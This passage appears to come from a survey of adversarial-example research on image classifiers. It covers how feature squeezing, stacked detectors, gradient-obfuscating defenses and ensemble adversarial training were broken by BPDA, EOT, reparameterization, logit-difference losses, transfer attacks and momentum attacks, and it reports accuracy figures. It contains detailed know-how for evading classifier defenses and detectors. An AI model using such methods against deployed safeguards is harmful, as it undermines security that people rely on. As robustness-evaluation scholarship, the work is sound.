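On MNIST, fooling the combination took 23% more distortion than fooling its strongest part. On CIFAR-10, it took 36% less than fooling color-depth reduction alone. This is odd because an image that passes the combined detector gets similar probabilities in all three versions, so unless two classes are nearly tied, it also fools the network after color reduction alone. The smallest distortion that defeats color reduction can therefore hardly be larger than the smallest that defeats the combination. The attack on color reduction probably missed smaller perturbations,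 in which case 0.945 overstates that filter's robustness. Gradients from the smoothed copy may have led the combined attack to perturbations that also survive rounding, though He and colleagues didn't test this.

Such figures depend on the attack used. In another experiment, they searched directly among images that already had the reduced color depth. At one bit on MNIST, this gave an average distortion of 7.49, almost twice the 3.86 of the simpler method. Some of that distortion was unavoidable, since just rounding the original digits to black and white introduces a distortion of 2.57.

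In a later version of their paper, Xu and colleagues disputed the result. The threshold that He and colleagues had used, 0.3076, came from earlier work, whereas the final MNIST detector rejected anything above 0.0029. Against this stricter detector and a different network, the same attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, and on 44% and 24% for two kinds of target. Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack could change pixels by any amount and often produced suspicious-looking digits. When they clipped the changes at 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, success fell to 1% without a target and 0% with one.

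The objection to the threshold is fair, but the 1% is weak evidence of robustness. The attack minimizes Euclidean distance, which allows large changes to a few pixels, and the largest pixel change in its successful examples averaged 0.79. Clipping such a perturbation at 0.3 removes much of what made it work. An attacker limited to 0.3 would search for the best perturbation within that limit from the start.

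Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the final detectors by strengthening the standard attacks, without adapting them to the defense. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack evaded detection on 32% of images at κ = 10, the setting Xu and colleagues had used, and on all of them at κ = 70. Squeezing tends to restore the true label of an adversarial example that has barely crossed the decision boundary, but a confident one keeps its wrong label in every squeezed copy. Xu and colleagues had observed that squeezing works so well against the standard attacks partly because those attacks change the image so little.

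Sharma and Chen's results were less damaging on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. BIM evaded the CIFAR-10 detector on every image with a maximum change of 0.07, about twice the usual budget. On MNIST it needed 0.9, which visibly distorts the digits. Neither experiment establishes how well the MNIST detector resists attacks with a maximum change of 0.3.

### Three detectors that nobody designed as a set

The developers of both defenses had chosen parts that would complement one another. For the third test, He and colleagues combined three existing CIFAR-10 detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The detector by Gong, Wang and Ku is a separate network trained to tell original images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues' detector does the same but takes the output of the classifier's inner layers as input. Feinman and colleagues' method measures how far an image is from training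 images with the same label in the classifier's last hidden layer, and flags the image if it is too far away.

The attack has to satisfy the classifier and all three detectors at once. Let Dⱼ(x) be the output of detector j, positive for an alarm and negative otherwise, and let D(x) be the largest of the three. D is then positive exactly when at least one detector raises an alarm. Following Carlini and Wagner, He and colleagues built a new classifier G with one class more than the original classifier F. It keeps F's logits for the N ordinary classes and gives the extra class, "adversarial", the logit

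G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ.

If the largest ordinary logit is 12, the extra class gets 18 and wins when D is 0.5, but gets 6 and loses when D is −0.5. This assumes that the largest logit is positive. Making G choose a wrong ordinary class therefore fools F and evades every detector, so an attacker can use the original attack on G unchanged. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is close to linear. If the penalty varied by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of c would work throughout.

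The attack's average distortion was 0.18 against the combined detectors, about 60% more than the 0.11 on the undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the detectors individually, Metzen and colleagues' detector increased the distortion by 34% and Gong and colleagues' by less than 5%. Their average distortion on an undefended network was 0.169, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the combination seems to have required a larger increase in distortion than any one detector.

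To see why combining the three detectors didn't make attacks much harder, He and colleagues designed attacks against each detector alone and tried them on the other two. The table gives the share of attacks that went undetected.

| Attack designed against | Undetected by Gong | Undetected by Metzen | Undetected by Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
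| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman and colleagues' detector added almost nothing, since it missed more than 90% of the attacks aimed at the other two. Carlini and Wagner had already explained this weakness by showing that, on CIFAR-10, the detector scored 80% of adversarial examples as more typical than the original images. The other two detectors each caught about half of the attacks designed against the other, so together they would have stopped many attackers who knew of only one. But an attacker who optimizes against all three at once doesn't need an attack on one detector to transfer to the others.

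### How much the combinations were worth

The increases in distortion matter less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.18 changes each color value by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. No one could see the change, so a defense that raises the required distortion by 60% from such a low starting point gives little protection. On MNIST, He and colleagues called both 3.87 and 4.76 small, but Carlini and Wagner, writing about another MNIST defense the same year, judged that people begin to notice the manipulation at 3.81. Both combinations may therefore have pushed some attacks on digits into the visible range, although the distortion for the undefended network in the specialist test was already close to that range, at 3.65.

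An attack that failed on more than 3% of all images would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding on 100 out of 100, so the finding that these attacks nearly always work is sound despite the small sample. The averages are less certain. He and colleagues report them without margins of error, and a difference as small as the 6% for the specialists could be due to chance.

They also weakened their claim between versions. In the preprint they concluded that combining weak defenses does not significantly improve robustness, and in the published paper they wrote that it "does not automatically improve" it. Three examples support the second wording better, and it allows that larger combinations might work. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three input transformations can't cover every kind of attack but that many diverse ones might. It trains a separate classifier for each transformation and combines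 their predictions. An adaptive attacker can add a term to the loss for each classifier, as He and colleagues did for the 11 networks that had to agree.

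## Obfuscated gradients: why failed attacks were mistaken for robustness

By 2018, researchers had broken many defenses one at a time, each with an attack built for it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for a common cause. They examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that ordinary attacks could not use. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

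In earlier cases of gradient masking, a network learned misleading gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" only for defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable, whether or not the designers intended it. They described three kinds (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients) and a way to overcome each.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

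A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, usually because some step in the defense jumps between values. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses, replaces each color value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 0.71 flips a digit.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defense when computing the output and substitutes a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. In the simplest case, a filter g sits in front of a classifier f and returns an image much like the one it received. Since g(x) ≈ x, the attacker treats the filter's derivative as 1:

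∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Suppose g rounds a pixel of 0.44 to 0, and the loss is twice the rounded value. The true gradient is zero. BPDA ignores the rounding when computing the gradient and gets 2, so the attacker raises the pixel. After four steps of 0.02, the pixel reaches 0.52, g rounds it to 1, and the loss rises from 0 to 2.

The general method, BPDA, works for any layer s without a useful derivative. The attacker finds a smooth function close to s, keeps s in the forward pass and uses the smooth function in the backward pass. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump at a threshold k/l with a ramp, min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1). Using the smooth function in both passes works much worse, because the attacker then optimizes against a different classifier. BPDA gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps.

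Thermometer encoding's designers had built their own attack for it, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced it to 0% at the same ε, and to 1% at about half that ε. BPDA also worked against color-depth reduction, the rounding filter used in feature squeezing.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

A defense that randomizes the network or its input produces a different gradient on every run. Suppose it picks one of two transformations with equal probability, and the gradients at some pixel are +3 and −1. The average is +1, so raising the pixel helps the attacker overall. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient from each run, so it raises the pixel half the time and lowers it half the time, and makes no progress on average.

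Expectation over Transformation (EOT) follows the gradient of the average loss instead:

∇ₓ E[J(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ J(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(tᵢ(x))

Here E is the average over the defense's random transformations t, and the attacker draws k new ones at each step. In the example, the average of ten draws is positive whenever at least three of them are +3, which happens 94.5% of the time.

Ten draws were also enough to break stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random units in the network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step, computed from one draw. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

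Another defense resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it at a random position to 331 pixels, which gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of these combinations and measured 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible". EOT doesn't need to try every combination, because a fresh sample at each step is enough to estimate the average over all of them. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong all ten times it was tested.

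### Vanishing and exploding gradients, and reparameterization

Some defenses clean the image with a long computation, such as a loop that searches for a similar but more typical image. The gradient through such a loop is the product of the derivatives of all its steps. If each of 20 steps halves or doubles the gradient, it shrinks or grows about a millionfold.

Reparameterization takes the loop out of the calculation. The attacker searches only among images that the cleaning function g would leave unchanged. This requires a differentiable function h such that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Writing the image as x = h(z) gives

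f(g(x)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)),

so the attacker can adjust z and differentiate through h and f alone.

Defense-GAN, a defense for MNIST, replaces each image with the closest digit that a trained image generator can produce. The generator can serve as h. In an appendix to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a search over z took less than a minute per image and found digits close to the originals that the classifier mislabeled. A perfect version of the defense would leave these digits unchanged, but the real one finds the closest digit only approximately, and it altered the adversarial digits enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the real system and succeeded 45% of the time. Reparameterization therefore defeated only an idealized defense, and BPDA and EOT accounted for most of the successful attacks in the case study.

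### Nine defenses from one conference

The table gives each defense's accuracy under the most effective attack on it. The attacks could change each color value by at most 0.031, or 0.015 for cascade adversarial training. For input transformations and Defense-GAN, the researchers instead limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

| Defense | Data | Attack | Accuracy left |
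|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations (cropping, compression, rebuilding from patches) | ImageNet | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector based on distances to neighboring images) | CIFAR-10 | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
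| PixelDefend (moves the image towards a more probable one) | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Iterative attack | 15% |

Breaking the detector required none of the three remedies. Athalye and colleagues attacked the classifier alone until it was very confident in the wrong label, and the detector accepted the resulting adversarial examples. Its designers had not proposed it as a defense, but they had argued that it was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues also broke each input transformation separately, and they cited He and colleagues' 2017 results to argue that combining the transformations would add little.

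The sample included every qualifying paper at the conference, so the researchers could not have picked only easy targets. They excluded two defenses with proofs, along with ensemble adversarial training, whose paper claimed only black-box robustness.

The two defenses that held up both train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues had already evaluated their adversarial training with the checks recommended by Athalye and colleagues, who could not lower its claimed accuracy. Cascade adversarial training, which trains a network partly on examples made for an earlier network, also held up, but its claim was modest. At ε = 0.015 it kept about 15% accuracy, while ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70%. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack and reported the low accuracy that resulted.

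Adding a gradient-hiding step to adversarial training could reduce robustness. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA lowered it to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned to resist only weak examples. PixelDefend did not make an adversarially trained network more robust.

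### Five warning signs

An evaluator can often tell that an attack has failed without knowing a better one, because some results are impossible if the attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- One-step attacks beat iterative attacks. An iterative attack can take the same step and then continue, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck at a local optimum.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. An attacker who knows the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack. Against thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples made on another model left 67% accuracy, while the designers' white-box attack left 80%. Strauss and colleagues' ensembles, which resisted an attack on all ten members better than an attack on one, gave a similar warning.
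- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. The attacker could simply submit a picture of another class.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random noise is a very inefficient attack, so a useful gradient should lead to such examples first.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success. The larger budget includes the smaller one, so robust accuracy cannot rise, and it should eventually reach zero.

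Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, reports several of these signs on CIFAR-10. A network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 16/255 classified 71% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM raised its accuracy to 77% at a budget of 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, while PGD reduced it to 0% at both budgets. An iterative attack like PGD should outperform a one-step attack like FGSM, but Gomes counts a very large gap between them as another sign of masking.

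Even a weak sign of obfuscated gradients can accompany a large overestimate of robustness. Another published defense kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. PGD with no limit on the perturbation failed on only 4% of images, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39%.

Different attacks may succeed on different images, so Athalye and colleagues also recommend taking the worst result across attacks for each image, then averaging over the images. If one attack fools half the images and another fools the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy on its own, but the defense's robust accuracy is zero.

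### Masking that the warning signs miss

The five signs can reveal a failed attack, but their absence doesn't prove that an attack has worked. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defense that injects random noise into a network. It showed none of the five signs, but the noise made the network less robust to attacks that used EOT. The paper recommends adding EOT attacks to the checklist.

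A subtler problem affects attacks that try to raise a wrong class's logit above the true class's. Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, found that one logit's gradient can overwhelm the other's and push the attack in a poor direction. Their attack works on the two logits separately before combining them. Of 17 defenses proposed since 2018, 6 had the problem, and the new attack lowered their measured robustness by about another 2%.

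The original checks are still in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs three of them to argue that its defense doesn't obfuscate gradients. Others compare the gradient with the actual change in the loss. *DRIFT* (2025) takes a small step η forwards and backwards along a random direction v and compares

[J(x + ηv) − J(x − ηv)] / 2η  with  v · ∇ₓJ(x).

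The two usually differed by 0.001 to 0.01, which the paper takes as evidence that the gradients are informative. If those are absolute differences, the evidence is weak. The median gradient had a length of 1.67, which on a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a slope of only about 0.004 in a typical random direction, within the range of those differences. Even perfect agreement would show only that the gradient is correct near x, while an attack needs it to be useful across the whole perturbation budget.

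*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) used a more direct test on defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, kept 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD at 8/255, nearly the same as its accuracy on unaltered images. When the researchers replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with random noise, PGD did about as well, so the true gradient had been useless to the attack. A black-box attack reduced accuracy to 27.2%. BPDA reduced it to 3.2% with the identity as the approximation, and to 0.02% with a network trained to imitate the compression.

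They think some other compression models were more resistant because their reconstructions were realistic, not because of masking. But most of their attacks used only ten steps. For one of the more realistic models, increasing this to 400 lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 24.4% to 6.5%. Grefenstette and colleagues had avoided this problem in their 2018 checks by doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling.

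*Auto-ART* (2026) automates the screening for gradient masking by combining three signals, including the gap between white-box and black-box results. It reports that 92% of the configurations it flags have gradient masking, but this figure doesn't show how many masked models it fails to flag.

### When the computer rounds the gradient to zero

Masking can also occur in a classifier with no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tests networks that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. For one mark, a network produced logits of 49.218 and −48.582. The probability of the wrong class should then be about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, contains the factor

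probabilities − true label = (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0),

so the gradient was zero for every pixel.

With the cross-entropy loss, an improved version of PGD left one network with 16.8% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 but 64.7% at 16/255. When the attack used the difference between the two logits as its loss, accuracy was 0% at every budget. A network of the same design, trained on easier images, kept 100% accuracy under cross-entropy even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value, but the logit difference reduced this to 0%. At budgets of 8/255 and below, this second network kept 100% accuracy under both losses, so some of its apparent robustness was real.

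Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits z before computing it:

J(t · z / Δ, y)

Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, which the attacker treats as a constant. At each step, the attacker chooses t to make the important part of the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. With two classes, that part is proportional to t / (Δ(1 + eᵗ)), which is largest at t ≈ 1.28. For the ballot logits, where Δ is 97.8, this gives about 0.003 instead of zero, which is enough for a sign step because it uses only the gradient's sign.

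Changing only the attack's loss, from cross-entropy to a new loss based on logit differences, cut the measured robust accuracy of one published CIFAR-10 defense from 79.12% to 40.12%. Carlini and Wagner's older loss, also based on logit differences, gave 40.07%, so an existing loss was enough to expose the defense. For the other 14 models tested on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, switching from cross-entropy to the new loss lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points.

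### How ensembles obfuscate gradients

Combining members can cause each of the three kinds of obfuscation. A majority vote shatters the gradient. In *MORA*, Yu and colleagues smooth the vote by dividing each member's logits by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities. Logits of 2.0 and 1.5 then give the leading class a probability of 0.993 instead of 0.62, which is close to a full vote but still has a gradient. If the logits differ by 2 instead of 0.5, the gradient almost vanishes again, so the attacker needs a divisor small enough to approximate the vote but large enough to keep the gradient usable. Members that round their internal values to a few levels also shatter gradients, and BPDA applies to them too.

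Choosing a member at random for each query makes the gradient stochastic. The attacker can handle this with EOT, and doesn't need to sample when there are only a few members. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the attacker can compute the average loss exactly by weighting each member's loss by the probability of choosing that member.

Gradients vanish when an ensemble passes its members' outputs through several sigmoids and logarithms, as in a design based on error-correcting codes, which was broken in 2020. A sigmoid turns a logit into a number p between 0 and 1, and its slope is p(1 − p). At a logit of 5 the slope is 0.0066, and two such slopes multiply to about 0.00004. At a logit of 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. The slope and the logarithm of p are then both zero, so the loss doesn't respond to small changes in the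 image. Attacking the logits directly avoids the sigmoids and logarithms.

### When members' gradients cancel

Members' gradients can also conflict when an attack adds them up, as Strauss and colleagues suspected, even if each gradient is good on its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag analyze members that are linear classifiers with two possible labels, y = 1 or −1. If the ensemble chooses member i with probability αᵢ and that member has weights wᵢ, the gradient of the average loss is

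−y Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ,

where each λᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as member i becomes less confident in the true label. PGD therefore behaves as if it were attacking a single classifier with a mixture of the members' weights, and that classifier may not belong to the ensemble.

A two-pixel example shows how this goes wrong. Members A and B are correct when their scores are positive, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1:

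A = 0.2 + 2δ₁ − δ₂

B = 0.2 − δ₁ + 2δ₂

Lowering the first pixel hurts A and helps B, while lowering the second does the reverse. The table gives the scores and the average cross-entropy loss for three perturbations.

| Change to the pixels (δ₁, δ₂) | Score of A | Score of B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| (−0.1, +0.1) | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.609 |

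PGD lowers both pixels from any starting point because that maximizes the average loss, but neither member misclassifies the resulting image. Lowering the first pixel and raising the second does fool A, so an ensemble that picks a member at random would misclassify that image half the time, even though PGD finds no adversarial example. More steps and random restarts don't help, since PGD has already found the maximum of its loss.

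Cancellation can reflect real robustness rather than masking. If the ensemble averages the two scores, its output is 0.2 + 0.5δ₁ + 0.5δ₂, which can't fall below 0.1. That ensemble is robust on this image because its members' weaknesses cancel in the output as well as in the gradient. The attack gives a misleading result only when the sum it optimizes differs from the rule that produces the prediction.

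If two members have exactly opposite gradients, their sum is zero and PGD doesn't move. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that training members to have dissimilar gradients can therefore make an ensemble look more robust than it is.

Members that the attack has already fooled can also distort the sum, which may have happened in Strauss and colleagues' tests. To avoid this, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) adds up separate losses for the members, and each loss drops to zero once its member is wrong. This would not help in the two-pixel example, because PGD stops before fooling either member. Attacking A and B separately and keeping the worse result for the image does find the adversarial example.

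## Ensemble adversarial training and stronger transfer attacks

Ensemble adversarial training uses several networks only during training. One network learns from adversarial examples generated with the help of the others, then classifies images alone. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to fix a kind of gradient masking that adversarial training itself can cause.

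### How a network learns to weaken its own attack

Adversarial training with an iterative attack is expensive. For ImageNet, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore trained an Inception v3 network with Step-LL, a one-step variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y_LL))

The trained network resisted one-step attacks but not iterative ones. Since iterative attacks rarely transferred between models, the researchers concluded that the network should also resist black-box attackers.

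Tramèr and colleagues found that it did not. Training on a one-step attack lowers the loss on the examples that this attack finds, and a network can achieve that in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much. Or it can bend its loss surface close to each image, so that the gradient there is a poor guide and the one-step example x′ is far from the worst one:

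J(θ, x′, y) ≪ max over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)

The second solution gives an equally low training loss, but the model remains vulnerable to adversarial examples. Training can reach this solution because it adjusts the same weights that the attack uses to compute its gradient.

The adversarially trained Inception v3 had moved towards the second solution. Step-LL achieved only 7% of the loss of an iterative attack on this network, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. The gradient was longer on average than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so it had not vanished, but it pointed in the wrong direction. The cosine similarity between one-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

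Adversarial training also made the perturbations weaker against other networks. At ε = 16/256, an undefended Inception v4 kept 60.8% accuracy against examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3, and 68.9% against examples computed on the adversarially trained one. So training had made the attack produce worse examples, rather than only teaching the network to recognize them.

### R+FGSM

If the loss surface is distorted only near the original image, an attacker can step away from the image before computing the gradient. R+FGSM does this with a random step of size α, followed by a gradient step that uses the rest of the budget:

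z = x + α · sign(random noise)

x′ = z + (ε − α) · sign(∇ J at z)

A one-pixel example shows why this can help. Suppose the loss rises slightly as the pixel gets darker, but dips and then climbs steeply as it gets brighter. FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point, so it darkens the pixel and barely increases the loss. A random step of half the budget towards brighter values reaches the steep part, where the gradient points towards even brighter values.

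Tramèr and colleagues used α = ε/2 and applied the same random step to Step-LL. The table gives accuracy under attack on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/256.

| Network | Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 30.4% | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 49.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% |
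| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 78.6% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

The random step requires no extra gradient computation, yet it more than halved the accuracy of the adversarially trained Inception v3. On that network, it even worked better than a first step along the gradient at the original image. The problem was milder in Inception ResNet v2, a larger architecture.

A transfer attack also exposed the gradient masking. The adversarially trained Inception v3 kept 73.4% accuracy against Step-LL examples computed on its own weights, but only 63.7% against those computed on Inception v4. Athalye and colleagues later listed a black-box attack beating a white-box attack as one of the warning signs of such masking.

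Training on R+FGSM instead of FGSM did not solve the problem at first. A network trained this way on MNIST had more than 90% accuracy against R+FGSM but 18% against 20 steps of PGD. In 2020, Wong and colleagues found that a very similar one-step method gives robustness comparable to that from PGD training if the step sizes are tuned and training is stopped early.

### Borrowing perturbations from fixed networks

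Ensemble adversarial training removes the network's control over the attack by computing many of the perturbations on other networks. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take two or three networks that have finished training, and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, choose a source at random from the frozen networks and the network in training.
3. Replace half the images in the batch with Step-LL examples computed on that source.
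4. Update the network in training to lower its loss on the whole batch, and repeat.

Perturbations from a frozen network do not depend on the weights being trained, so the network in training can't lower its loss on them by distorting its own gradient. The perturbations are still reasonably strong attacks on it because adversarial examples transfer between networks. They can also be computed in advance, so each batch takes less computation on average than in ordinary adversarial training, although the Inception v3 networks needed 280 passes through the data instead of 187.

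Tramèr and colleagues then measured robustness to transfer, using three networks that were not used in training. They ran five attacks (Step-LL with and without a random step, FGSM, BIM and PGD) on each network and on all three jointly, for a total of 20 transfer attacks. The last column gives the accuracy under the most damaging of the 20.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | White-box Step-LL | Strongest transfer attack |
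|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial, two frozen networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial, three frozen networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
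| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial, two frozen networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble adversarial training raised accuracy under transfer attacks by about seven points over ordinary adversarial training on both architectures, but slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Adding a third frozen network raised accuracy under transfer by only another 0.6 points. It also lowered accuracy against white-box Step-LL by 13.3 points, because the network in training now supplied a quarter of the perturbations instead of a third. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the network in training, and little from the variety of sources.

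The method also reduced gradient masking. On the two Inception v3 networks, Step-LL achieved 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7%, and two gradient steps again did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step. But the method gave no real white-box robustness. Against iterative attacks and Step-LL with a random step, the networks did about as badly as the adversarially trained Inception v3 had. Robustness was claimed only against attackers who could not see the networks' weights.

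Even that claim depended on the 20 attacks. The most damaging were single FGSM steps, because the iterative attacks transferred poorly. Attacking the three outside networks jointly did no more damage than attacking them one at a time. Tramèr and colleagues proved a bound on the error under a future attack, but it includes a term for how much that attack differs from the training attacks, so it guarantees little against an attack that transfers much better.

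### The NIPS 2017 competition

A contest that Google Brain ran at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, soon tested the method against other people's attacks. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes, teams submitted programs that attacked or defended ImageNet classifiers, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense. Attackers could not query the defenses. For each batch of 100 images, the organizers randomly chose a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, and each program had 500 seconds to process the batch.

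The ensemble-adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 ranked first among 70 defenses in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% over all attacks. The organizers had chosen easy images, on which the network scored 97.9% without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network.

In the final round, the released network served as a baseline and finished 56th of 107. Its average accuracy was 77.3%, and one attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. By then attackers could compute gradients on the network's actual weights, and the final round also used new images, so the failure cannot be attributed to transfer alone.

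| Defense | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser (team TSAIL) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, in front of the released network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image, in front of the released network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Released network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defense used a second network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it. The contest ranked defenses by average accuracy, which rewards resistance to the many weak attacks that teams submitted. Accuracy against the worst attack matters more for security, and the defense that did best by that measure finished only 24th. That defense and the contest's runner-up both applied random transformations to the input before passing it to the released network. The runner-up averaged its predictions over 30 of these transformations,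 and its designers noted that attackers in the contest did not know about this step. EOT later broke a defense of the same kind.

TSAIL, from Tsinghua University, also won both attack tracks. Its untargeted attack, which used several source models and a new update rule, fooled the defenses 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for FGSM.

### Attacking several source models at once

Liu and colleagues designed their joint attack for black-box use, reasoning that an image that fools several known networks is more likely to fool another. For a target class t, their attack minimizes

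−log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t | x′) ) + λ · d(x′, x),

where pᵢ(t | x′) is the probability that source network i gives to t, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d measures the distance from the original image. In their experiments they set λ to zero and controlled the distance through the size of the steps.

They made each adversarial example against four of their five ImageNet networks together and tested it on the fifth. Untargeted examples left the fifth network with at most 6% accuracy, compared with 5% to 39% for examples made on a single network, even though the single-network examples altered the images more. The gain was larger for targeted attacks. Examples made on one network led another to choose the intended class at most 4% of the time, but using four networks raised the rate to between 11% and 46%.

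They also sent targeted examples to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labeling service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged that 18% of the examples made on four networks received labels close to the target class, compared with 2% of those made on one network.

Differences between the tests may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that a joint attack gave no advantage against ensemble adversarial training. Liu and colleagues attacked undefended networks, and their typical change to a pixel was larger than the maximum that Tramèr and colleagues allowed. Under that smaller limit, the attacker also needed iterative steps that would transfer.

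### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe the rule behind TSAIL's winning attack. They argue that FGSM underfits the source network, because one large step ignores the curvature of the loss, while BIM overfits it by following every local detail into a poor maximum that other networks don't share. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows its sign:

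gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values gives each step equal weight, whatever the gradient's size. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. At μ = 0 the attack is BIM, and at μ = 1, the value in the competition entry, earlier gradients keep their full weight.

Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel is +3, −2, +3 and −2 over four steps. BIM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, 1, 4 and 2, so the pixel moves up every time and uses the whole budget.

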